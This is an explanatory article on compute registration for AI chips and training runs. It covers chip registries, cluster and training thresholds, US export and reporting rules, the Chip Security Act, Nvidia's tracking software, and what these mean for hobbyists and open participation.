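# Compute registration for GPUs and large AI training runs, and its effect on open participation

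## What it means to register computing power

Compute registration is a duty to declare AI hardware, or large computations run on it, to a public authority. ("Compute" means computing power.) Depending on the proposal, the duty falls on chip makers, data-centre operators or the companies that build AI models, and the authority may be a national government or an international body. The idea entered US policy in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, the computations that produce an AI model or train an existing one further. Since then, some rules have taken effect, some have lapsed, and the most ambitious proposals have not been implemented.

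### What the chips do

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. Roughly speaking, a computer trains a language model by turning a stretch of text into numbers and passing them through the model's layers to predict the next word. It compares the prediction with the actual next word, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The largest runs repeat this over trillions of words.

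Almost all the arithmetic in that loop is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the weights of each layer form one or more of these grids. Suppose a tiny layer receives the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the weights leading to one of its outputs are 0.5, 0 and 2. The output is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6.5. A real layer does the same with thousands of inputs and outputs, for many words at once. Tracing the error back to the weights is also matrix multiplication, and takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction.

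Most of these products do not depend on one another, so they can be computed at the same time, which a graphics processing unit (GPU) does well. Engineers designed GPUs to draw video game images, which also requires many small, independent calculations. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for training. Gaming cards and data-centre processors do the same kind of arithmetic, which complicates regulation. Sastry and colleagues reserve the term "AI chip" for high-end data-centre processors aimed at AI work, and most proposals try to make a similar distinction.

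### The size of a job and the speed of a machine

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The total number of FLOP measures how big a training run is, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. People often confuse the two because the abbreviations look alike.

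By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), 2 for the prediction and 4 for tracing the error. Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Chips are idle for much of the time while data is moved, so the estimates here assume 30% of peak speed, as Sastry and colleagues do. At that speed, one H100 would take a little under five days. Eight would take about 14 hours at the same efficiency, but the total number of FLOP would be the same.

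Biden's order used both units, setting thresholds of 10^26 operations for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, which is a set of chips that can work together on one job. The run threshold is more than 800,000 times the number of operations used to train the small model above. A single H100 would take over 10,000 years to perform that many operations. A hundred thousand H100s, whose combined peak speed is close to the cluster threshold, would take about 39 days.

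Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting enough computing power for 10^26 operations costs at least $100 million. But their own inputs, including a price of $5.60 per H100 per hour, give more than $500 million. The $100 million figure matches a run of GPT-4's estimated size, which is a fifth as large. Either amount was far beyond an individual's budget in 2024.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

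A registration rule can attach to any of three things, and the choice decides who has to fill in the form.

If the rule covers individual chips, the firms that make and sell them would naturally do the filing. Sastry and colleagues describe a registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, by an employee of the AI company Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, adds that manufacturers already mark these chips with serial numbers, so the authority would mainly have to record who owns each one. Malaysia plans a narrower rule that would require data centres to declare how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use, but only for GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

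Whoever owns or operates a cluster files its registration. Biden's order told companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large enough cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any computing power that works as a single system, even when the parts are far apart, whereas the order counted only chips in a single data centre. A project that links machines across several sites would therefore be a cluster under the paper's definition but not under the order's.

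A rule about training runs covers how hardware is used, so the developer is the obvious filer. But most developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which already track usage because they bill by the hour. The essay in Asterisk therefore suggests that the developer, the data centre or both could file, with the second report as a check on the first. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a seller or cloud provider to verify its customers' identities, supports this kind of filing. Its practical weakness is that some data-centre operators supply only the building, power and cooling and, as an analyst told The Straits Times, may know little about who ultimately uses the machines inside.

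None of these records can replace the others. A chip registry may show that a company has 50,000 chips, but not whether they are running one enormous job or a thousand small ones. A report of a training run describes the job, but an authority that doesn't know where the chips are is unlikely to notice a job that nobody reported. Many proposals therefore combine them. A registry of sales between manufacturers and data centres would never require a student or hobbyist who rents one GPU for a weekend to fill in a form, while a reporting duty on developers could, if the threshold were low enough.

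### Registration, licensing, tracking and bans

Registration requires a company to tell the authority about a cluster, after which it may switch the cluster on. Under a licensing system, the company would have to wait for permission, which the authority could refuse.

The US Commerce Department's November 2026 rule is a form of licensing. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes it as a restriction on chip sales to third-party data centres, with licence requirements for five additional countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence when a foreign data centre will give companies from China, Russia and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, or roughly 750 H100s. Total Processing Performance is the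 US export-control measure of chip speed, adjusted for numerical precision.

Location tracking checks where a chip physically is. It doesn't require a public list of owners, and a chip can be registered without transmitting anything. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sent abroad have been diverted. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes this requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a committee version under which periodic on-site audits would also count.

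Bans stop the activity outright. The AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland covers, would block sales to China of chips in the same class as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Researchers have also discussed building bans into the hardware, for example with chips that stop working when a digital certificate expires, although Sastry and colleagues call such mechanisms highly speculative.

People on opposite sides of this debate often have different measures in mind. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of the same name, cites the bill's text, which rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (software that limits where a chip will run). On that evidence, the slogan's objection to kill switches applies much more to remote disabling than to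 the bill.

The line between registration and licensing is less clear than the definitions suggest. The essay in Asterisk proposes that anyone with a large number of chips should "preregister" training runs. The developer would declare what it is training, which safety measures are in place and which tests it will conduct. If the authority found the run noncompliant, it could impose fines or criminal penalties, confiscate chips or order an end to the run. A declaration backed by those powers works much like a licence. Critics therefore have some reason to take "register" to mean "ask permission", although supporters who call a particular rule a mere notification may be right about that rule. The difference depends on what the authority may do after it receives the form.

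### The case for regulating through hardware

Any harm from AI comes through software, so a focus on chips needs some justification. The fullest one comes from Sastry and eighteen colleagues at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes.

Sastry and colleagues start from the link between computation and capability. The computation used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months after 2010 and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Developers paid for it because larger runs reliably produced more capable models. A government that knows who can carry out the largest runs therefore has a fair idea of who can build the most capable general-purpose systems. Sastry and colleagues argue that waiting to regulate a model until it is in use is riskier, because copies spread easily and anyone with a copy can run it on comparatively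 little hardware.

That leaves the inputs to training: data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Sastry and colleagues single out chips on four grounds.

- Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and data centres for such machines can cover several football fields.
- Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Published data and algorithms are nothing like this. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed.
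- Chips are quantifiable. An inspector can count them and look up their speed, which nobody can do with talent.
- Few firms make them. At the time of the paper TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, with machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design.

In *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge summary for the public, Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, compared computing power to nuclear materials. He said international rules on nuclear supplies also focus on an input that is slow, difficult and expensive to make.

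The case is strong for the largest general-purpose models but weakens as the scale falls, as Sastry and colleagues concede. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10^23 operations. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also reduce the hardware needed for a given level of capability each year. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the machines inside are computing.

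The same authors recommend exempting consumer-scale hardware from these rules. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to data-centre AI chips would exclude nearly all chips.

Critics doubt that registration would stay confined to large companies, because a threshold that only those companies reach today may cover ordinary hardware later. Even a duty that forbids nothing takes time and money, and it brings exposure and uncertainty. Critics are particularly concerned about open participation, meaning AI research and building by hobbyists, students and volunteer projects outside large institutions. Some of these people later become important researchers, and critics worry that paperwork might put them off before they begin.

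### Main steps, 2023 to 2026

- October 2023, lapsed rule: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with reporting duties for large training runs and clusters. President Trump revokes it in January 2025.
- February 2024, proposal: Sastry and colleagues outline an international AI chip registry.
- August 2024, law: the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
- September 2024, proposal: the US Commerce Department publishes a draft rule on regular reporting of large training runs and clusters.
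- January 2025, lapsed rule: the Commerce Department publishes the AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports. It never enforces the rule and formally rescinds it in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA reports.
- September 2025, law: California enacts SB 53, which covers developers of the largest models.
- November 2025, proposal: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, publishes a draft international agreement that covers clusters.
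- November 2026, proposal: Malaysia's trade minister announces plans for a law to monitor data centres and their chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).
- November 2026, law: the Commerce Department's licensing rule for chips in foreign data centres takes effect.
- December 2026, proposal: congressional leaders agree to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's unnamed sources.

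## Registering individual chips from factory to owner

A chip registry would open a record for each AI chip at the factory and keep it current until someone scraps the chip. Such registries exist only as proposals so far. Sastry and colleagues outline an international one. Under the OHGOOD proposal (Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database), an international non-profit would run the registry. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis evaluated a national registry under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes the most demanding version, in which chip records form part of a system for pausing AI development worldwide.

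All four have much the same main steps, but they differ in which chips count and in what happens when one of those chips reaches a private buyer.

### From the factory to the first owner

The record starts with an identifier. The chips' existing serial numbers are weak identifiers because anyone can copy them and a determined owner can remove them. OHGOOD calls for an identifier that resists removal and forgery and that software can read. One way to provide this is to build a secret cryptographic key into each chip. The registry sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the registry checks the signature against the details that the manufacturer filed, so a copied label would fail. Separate security components that do this cost less than a dollar, while an AI chip retails for more than $40,000. But the key would have to be on the same piece of silicon as the processor,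 because a smuggler could move a separate component to another board.

Sastry and colleagues mention another method, the physically unclonable function, which uses tiny manufacturing variations as a fingerprint. They say it is an open question how to add any identifier cheaply without harming the chip. OHGOOD would start with ordinary serial numbers and improve on them later.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that every factory making qualifying chips report how many it produced, their specifications and who bought them. Inspectors would compare these reports with the factory's production logs, customs and shipping papers, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. To hide output, a factory would have to falsify several of these records, some of which other organizations keep.

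An unrecorded chip at this stage is a "ghost chip", named after the ghost gun, a privately made firearm without a serial number. Sastry and colleagues doubt there would be many. A secret factory near the state of the art would be extremely hard to build, and they think existing factories are unlikely to under-report. Instruments on the production line, or a check on a factory's purchases of materials, could expose under-reporting.

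That seems right about manufacturing, but a black market in unregistered chips can run on genuine chips that drop out of the record after their first sale. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS, which identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025. They included A100s, H100s and AD102-series chips, a design Nvidia also sells in gaming cards.

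From the first sale on, the record depends on people with a reason to lie. If only the seller reported the sale, a smuggler could claim to have passed the chips to a buyer who never received them. OHGOOD would require the buyer, and preferably both parties, to confirm the sale within about seven days. The buyer can also prove possession by having the chip sign a message, whereas a seller can hardly prove that it no longer has the chip. This is awkward for resellers, who would have to unpack and install every chip to get its signature. Each company would verify its identity when it opened an account and would name its ultimate owners, so that a shell company could not buy on someone else's behalf.

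Once the chip is installed, the record would also show where it is and what its owner says it is for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes routine audits by certified third parties, surprise inspections, and software that raises an alarm, for example when a chip belonging to one laboratory reports from another region.

An auditor could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of a data centre's chips were missing, a random check of 60 entries would find at least one gap about 95% of the time, whether the site held 5,000 chips or 50,000. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a real chip. US prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). They say that an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought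 about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of equipment went on to China within a few weeks. No court has ruled on those claims. A cryptographic check would detect a replica that a simple count would miss, but a genuine chip could pass the check and be shipped elsewhere the next day.

### Resale, failure and scrapping

Data centres replace their chips as faster ones appear. OHGOOD predicts that owners will sell most of the old ones, though a few, such as intelligence agencies, would rather destroy theirs. A registry therefore has to deal with a large second-hand trade, in which some chips will end up with private individuals.

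OHGOOD proposes a "low-risk transfer" for chips sold to someone very unlikely to use them for dangerous training. The seller would record that the sale took place and attach an identifier such as a retailer's order number, and tracking would then stop. If the chip later turned up in a laboratory training a high-risk model, investigators could start from the order number. A high-risk organisation that bought a chip back from a private owner would have to re-enter it in the register, on the reasoning that the organisation has more staff and knows the rules better. Retailers that sell large numbers of chips out of the register would face audits, because a shop could supply smugglers by reporting sales to thousands of invented hobbyists.

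Rentals work in a similar way. The cloud provider would record who is renting which chips, with less detail for small customers.

The last entry, for destruction, loss or theft, is also the easiest to fake, because an owner can sell a chip illegally and report it as burnt out, and the record will look the same as for a real failure. OHGOOD proposes an investigation when large numbers of chips disappear this way. It also suggests a deposit to give owners a reason to keep the record accurate. The chip's maker would pay, say, 5% of the price, which would then be paid out in five annual instalments to whoever owned the chip at the time. On a $40,000 chip that is $2,000, or $400 a year. An unclaimed instalment would be a sign that something had happened to the chip. The incentive is small compared with the profit from smuggling, and it ends after five years, but it costs the authorities little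 and would catch carelessness as well as fraud.

### Which chips, and at what cost

OHGOOD would cover any chip that could feasibly play a significant part in training a high-risk model. The proposal gives reasons both for and against registering doubtful chips. Registering them is safer, because dropping a chip from a register is easy while tracing one that was never on it is hard. Leaving them out makes the organisation smaller and easier to agree on. The first reason is close to what critics fear, since it favours a broad register at the start and relies on somebody to trim it later. The proposal does provide for older generations of chips to be dropped as they become obsolete for advanced AI work.

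*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that an international working group set the threshold for which chips are covered, using standard performance tests such as MLPerf, which measures how fast hardware trains and runs AI models. Such a threshold is more precise than a judgement about risk, but it encourages manufacturers to design chips just below it. Nvidia developed the H800 and H20 in response to earlier US export limits. Convergence Analysis focuses on "high-end AI chips" and estimates that Nvidia and AMD hold over 95% of that market.

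Sastry and colleagues would limit tracking to particular chips, or volumes of chips, where individuals have little privacy at stake. They also think that before setting up a registry, governments should decide how far to exempt small consumers and consider how a corrupt or oppressive official might misuse the records. They cite as a precedent the US rule that a business must report any cash payment above $10,000, which already applies to a reseller who accepts cash for a $40,000 chip.

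OHGOOD's default is to publish the whole register, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with its list of nuclear reactors. This would reveal little about a large cloud company that competitors could not guess, but it would show burglars which homes hold an expensive chip. The low-risk exemption would therefore have to work from the first day.

Convergence Analysis gives the most concrete account of cost and politics. It argues that registering chips at manufacture would be cheap because BIS would deal with only two or three American vendors, but that tracking the chips afterwards would be much harder. US law has precedents for making American organisations report transfers of military goods, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. The US government would have to extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made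 abroad with American technology, and threaten to cut off companies that refused. The group expected allies to object.

It also said that a president could order a registry immediately, that BIS lacked the money to run one well, and that a deadlocked Congress was unlikely to pass a law. But Congress is now close to passing a tracking bill, and the executive branch has issued a licensing rule, though neither creates a general registry.

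Convergence Analysis concludes that registration would not reduce innovation by itself, since it forbids nothing. It also notes that a registry would make later limits on computing power more practical. Supporters of a worldwide pause want a registry for that reason. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes penalties for non-compliance that could include losing access to firmware updates, cloud services and even electricity or an internet connection. These possible later uses matter to owners deciding whether to trust a registry.

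### How close the law comes

The rules governments have adopted or are about to adopt are export and diversion controls, meant to keep advanced chips away from China and certain other countries. None of them requires a private buyer in the United States to register a chip.

The US rule of January 2026 concerns chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations considers its restrictions better than unconditional exports but says they permit very large sales without enforceable safeguards. The government has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese customers case by case. Eastland reports that in late 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped making them.

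Members of Congress introduced the **Chip Security Act** in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that in early December the last committee chairman whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

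As introduced, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on each covered chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The location requirement, as worded, would not cover a sale from one American to another. Manufacturers might still fit the mechanism to every chip, since separate domestic and export versions would cost more. An American buyer could then own a chip with tracking features that no law required for that sale.

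How intrusive the bill would be depends on the method. It would accept site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chip itself, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The signal is the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September that it was also the cheapest. A sworn statement is the weakest method because smugglers can lie in it.

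The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March 2026 that the requirements were new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could comply. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence to operate before it connected. If that requirement applied inside the United States, it would affect private owners in a way the present bill does not.

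**Nvidia's tracking software.** The industry's objection became much weaker when Nvidia made tracking a condition of business. Data centres install its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, on their own servers. The software reports temperature, power use and faults, and it estimates location partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers and return. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. One measurement rarely shows which country a chip is in, so the method needs servers in several places.

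At first customers could decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software, and for that reason Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to be much use against smuggling. In early November 2026, Southeast Asian cloud companies learned that they needed the software to become official Nvidia partners. By the end of the month, Nvidia had extended the requirement to all cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds".

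TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. The software can't disable a chip, and Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who fail to comply. Nvidia has built a partial, privately controlled registry that US officials can use when they inspect a foreign site.

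Malaysian data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports, electricity use, locations, operators and largest customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government wants to compare the chips a site imported with the power it draws. This could reveal a nearly empty hall, but it would not show exactly how many chips are there. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, neither necessarily draws its full rating in use, and cooling and networking take an unknown share of the total. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without either, a missing chip would be hard to identify.

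In November the ministry had no details from operators about their customers in China. An analyst told The Straits Times this was understandable, because operators had never had to provide them and most had signed confidentiality agreements. The government expects to present its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The duty would fall on data centres, so a private buyer would not have to declare anything.

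The **BIS rule of November 2026** is in force and comes closest to a chain of custody. It sets a limit of 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), summed across all the chips involved, for customers from China and other restricted countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will exceed this limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) divides the limit by the H100's TPP of 15,832, which gives 757.96, so 758 H100s would exceed it.

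The duty still applies after the chips are sold. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre needs its own authorisation if it later begins renting installed chips to restricted customers above that line. Sellers must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data centre will not provide them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

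A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if BIS receives monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This is most of what a registry would hold, but it leaves out serial numbers, so BIS could learn that 500 chips went to Jakarta without being able to identify one that later turned up elsewhere.

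The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it supported a bill that would let it regulate this. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. The rule covers only exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not apply to chips in American data centres.

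### A second-hand H100

Suppose an American data centre retires its H100s after three years, and a hobbyist in Ohio buys one from a reseller. The table shows who would have to act under each scheme.

| Scheme | Who reports the sale | What the hobbyist does |
|---|---|---|
| International registry of Sastry and colleagues | The reseller | Gives the reseller a name for the record, unless the registry exempts small buyers |
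| OHGOOD | The reseller, as a low-risk sale with an order number | Nothing further; tracking stops |
| BIS registry in Convergence Analysis | The reseller, to BIS | Probably gives the reseller a name for the report |
| Chain of custody in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | The parties, through a central database | Goes on record as owner, with the chip's location and declared use |
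| Chip Security Act, as introduced | Nobody | Nothing |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

OHGOOD's result depends on the register treating a single privately owned H100 as low-risk. It should, because one H100 would need thousands of years to reach the training threshold in Biden's order. The deposit complicates this slightly, because two instalments of $400 would remain on a three-year-old chip that cost $40,000 new, and the hobbyist might have to stay on the register to collect them.

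Under current law, the answer is different for a buyer in Kuala Lumpur. The five-country licence requirement also covers transfers within those countries, and it is separate from the 12,000,000 line, of which one H100 is about 0.13%. Read literally, the requirement means a Malaysian reseller would need a US licence to sell a single covered chip to a Malaysian hobbyist, unless one of the remaining licence exceptions applied. The hobbyist in Ohio can sell the H100 to a neighbour without a licence under the rule, but posting it to a buyer in Thailand would make the hobbyist an exporter, who could then need one.

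## Registering clusters of chips

A single H100 could not train a frontier model in its owner's lifetime, but a hundred thousand in one building could do it in weeks. Cluster rules target such concentrations of chips. They leave the owner of a single chip alone if the size threshold is high and "cluster" is sensibly defined, but proposals differ enormously on both. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold at about 101,000 H100s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold of 16.

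### What counts as one cluster

A regulator usually starts by adding up the peak speeds of the chips, but a chip's peak speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Shorter numbers take less work, so an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second and did not specify the precision. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 50,500 at 8 bits, so the order left unclear whether a company with 70,000 had to report them.

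Total Processing Performance removes most of this ambiguity by multiplying speed by the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step combines a multiplication and an addition, which count as two operations. An H100 performs about 495 trillion of these steps per second at 16 bits, which gives 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. At 8 bits it performs 990 trillion, and 2 × 990 × 8 is also 15,840. When the results differ, the regulator uses the highest. A cluster's score is the sum of its chips' scores, so 16 H100s score 253,440.

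The sum is only useful if the regulator knows which chips to add. A cloud company may own a million chips in forty cities, and it is hard to judge from that total what any one site can do. Biden's order therefore counted the machines in a single data centre. Scher and colleagues also count by building, since they would forbid more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

Buildings are easy to inspect, but one building often holds equipment from unrelated firms. Suppose thirty small firms each own a single server with eight H100s and keep it in the same commercial data centre. A strict count by building would add these up to 240 H100s, so a start-up with one server would be in a regulated facility because of its neighbours.

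Network speed is a better guide to whether machines can work together. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and a slow link leaves them waiting. Biden's order counted only machines joined by data-centre networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. The link could be indirect, so if machine A had a fast connection to B, and B had one to C, all three counted. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 400 gigabits per second or more as standard inside a modern data centre, and uses 100 megabits per second for a consumer connection, which is 4,000 times slower than 400 gigabits. Volunteers' home computers would therefore have failed the order's network test as well as its single-site test.

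Ownership determines who files the registration. This is simple when a firm keeps its own chips in its own building, but not when one company owns the chips, another houses them and a third rents them. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 avoids this problem by counting what restricted customers can use, regardless of who owns the machines.

### The thresholds in one unit

The table converts each threshold to H100-equivalents. The costs use Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, and exclude buildings and power. A training threshold doesn't correspond to a fixed number of chips, because a small cluster can match a large one by running for longer, so the table gives the number of H100s that would reach it in 100 days at 30% of peak speed.

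| Rule or proposal | Line as written | H100-equivalents | Cost of that many H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, clusters (lapsed) | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Commerce Department draft reporting rule, clusters (never adopted) | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Commerce Department rule of November 2026 (in force; a licence, for exports) | 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | $24 million |
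| Scher and colleagues, clusters (proposal) | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | $500,000 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (proposal) | More than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 | About 8, if these are H100s | $250,000 |
| Executive Order 14110 and the draft rule, training | 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 for 100 days | $1.2 billion |
| Scher and colleagues, ban on training | 10^24 FLOP | 390 for 100 days | $12 million |
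| Scher and colleagues, ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | 39 for 100 days | $1.2 million |
| Scher and colleagues, monitored training | 10^22 FLOP | 4 for 100 days | $125,000 |

The cluster thresholds serve largely unrelated purposes. The American reporting threshold was meant to identify the few companies at the frontier. The export threshold is meant to catch medium-sized data centres serving the wrong customers. The thresholds at 8 and 16 belong to plans for stopping the development of more capable AI altogether, which have to account for computing clusters even in university laboratories.

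### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Rahman notes that the threshold for reporting a training run was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 FLOP if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data, and that developers also had to disclose how they handled cybersecurity and risk.

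*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) argues that a legislator can use a training line to target a level of performance and the associated risk, although models occasionally improve in surprising leaps. The cluster line added an earlier warning, because a rule about training runs would not cover a company that had just finished a building full of chips and had not yet trained anything there. A cluster exactly at the line would need about 39 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a report filed when the building opened could arrive before the first such run ended. But 39,000 H100s could cross the training line in 100 days without counting as a reportable cluster.

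Very few buildings were large enough to reach the order's threshold. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, two months after the order lapsed, was xAI's Colossus. It had about $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. By Sastry and colleagues' power figures, a cluster at the threshold would have drawn about 125 megawatts before cooling. No hobbyist or university had a cluster close to that size.

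The draft rule that BIS published in September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on any training run or cluster above the order's thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent the companies questions and given them 30 days to reply. The draft kept the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking condition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which narrowed the definition slightly. BIS expected no more than about 15 companies to report.

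Two features of this design would still have worried a cautious hobbyist. The draft's definition of who was covered included individuals, so only the high threshold kept private citizens out. The order also required the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. Supporters had a good reason for that flexibility, because hardware changes faster than law. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of June 2030 will need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts if growth continues, which would make a cluster of 101,000 H100s look ordinary. The Secretary could have raised the threshold to exempt companies that no longer mattered, or lowered it to cover smaller clusters.

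BIS took comments on its proposed reporting rule until October 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Apart from a pilot survey that BIS ran in early 2024, the reporting system never operated, so there is no record of what regular filing costs or whom it discourages. The order does show that a government can write a cluster rule that no individual would have to file under. But it lasted only fifteen months, too short a time to learn whether the reporting threshold would have stayed where it was.

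### A line at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which holds that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They say the political will for this does not exist today, and describe a staged version that begins with transparency measures.

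The agreement regulates training runs by size. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and larger runs are forbidden. Rahman reports a lower ban, at 10^23 FLOP, for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would forbid training either one from scratch again.

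They give two main reasons for setting the lines so low. Nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model, and losing some useful research to a line that is too low is better than risking the catastrophe that could follow from one that is too high. Algorithms also improve, so a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model in a few years than it does now. Both lines could change during negotiations or later.

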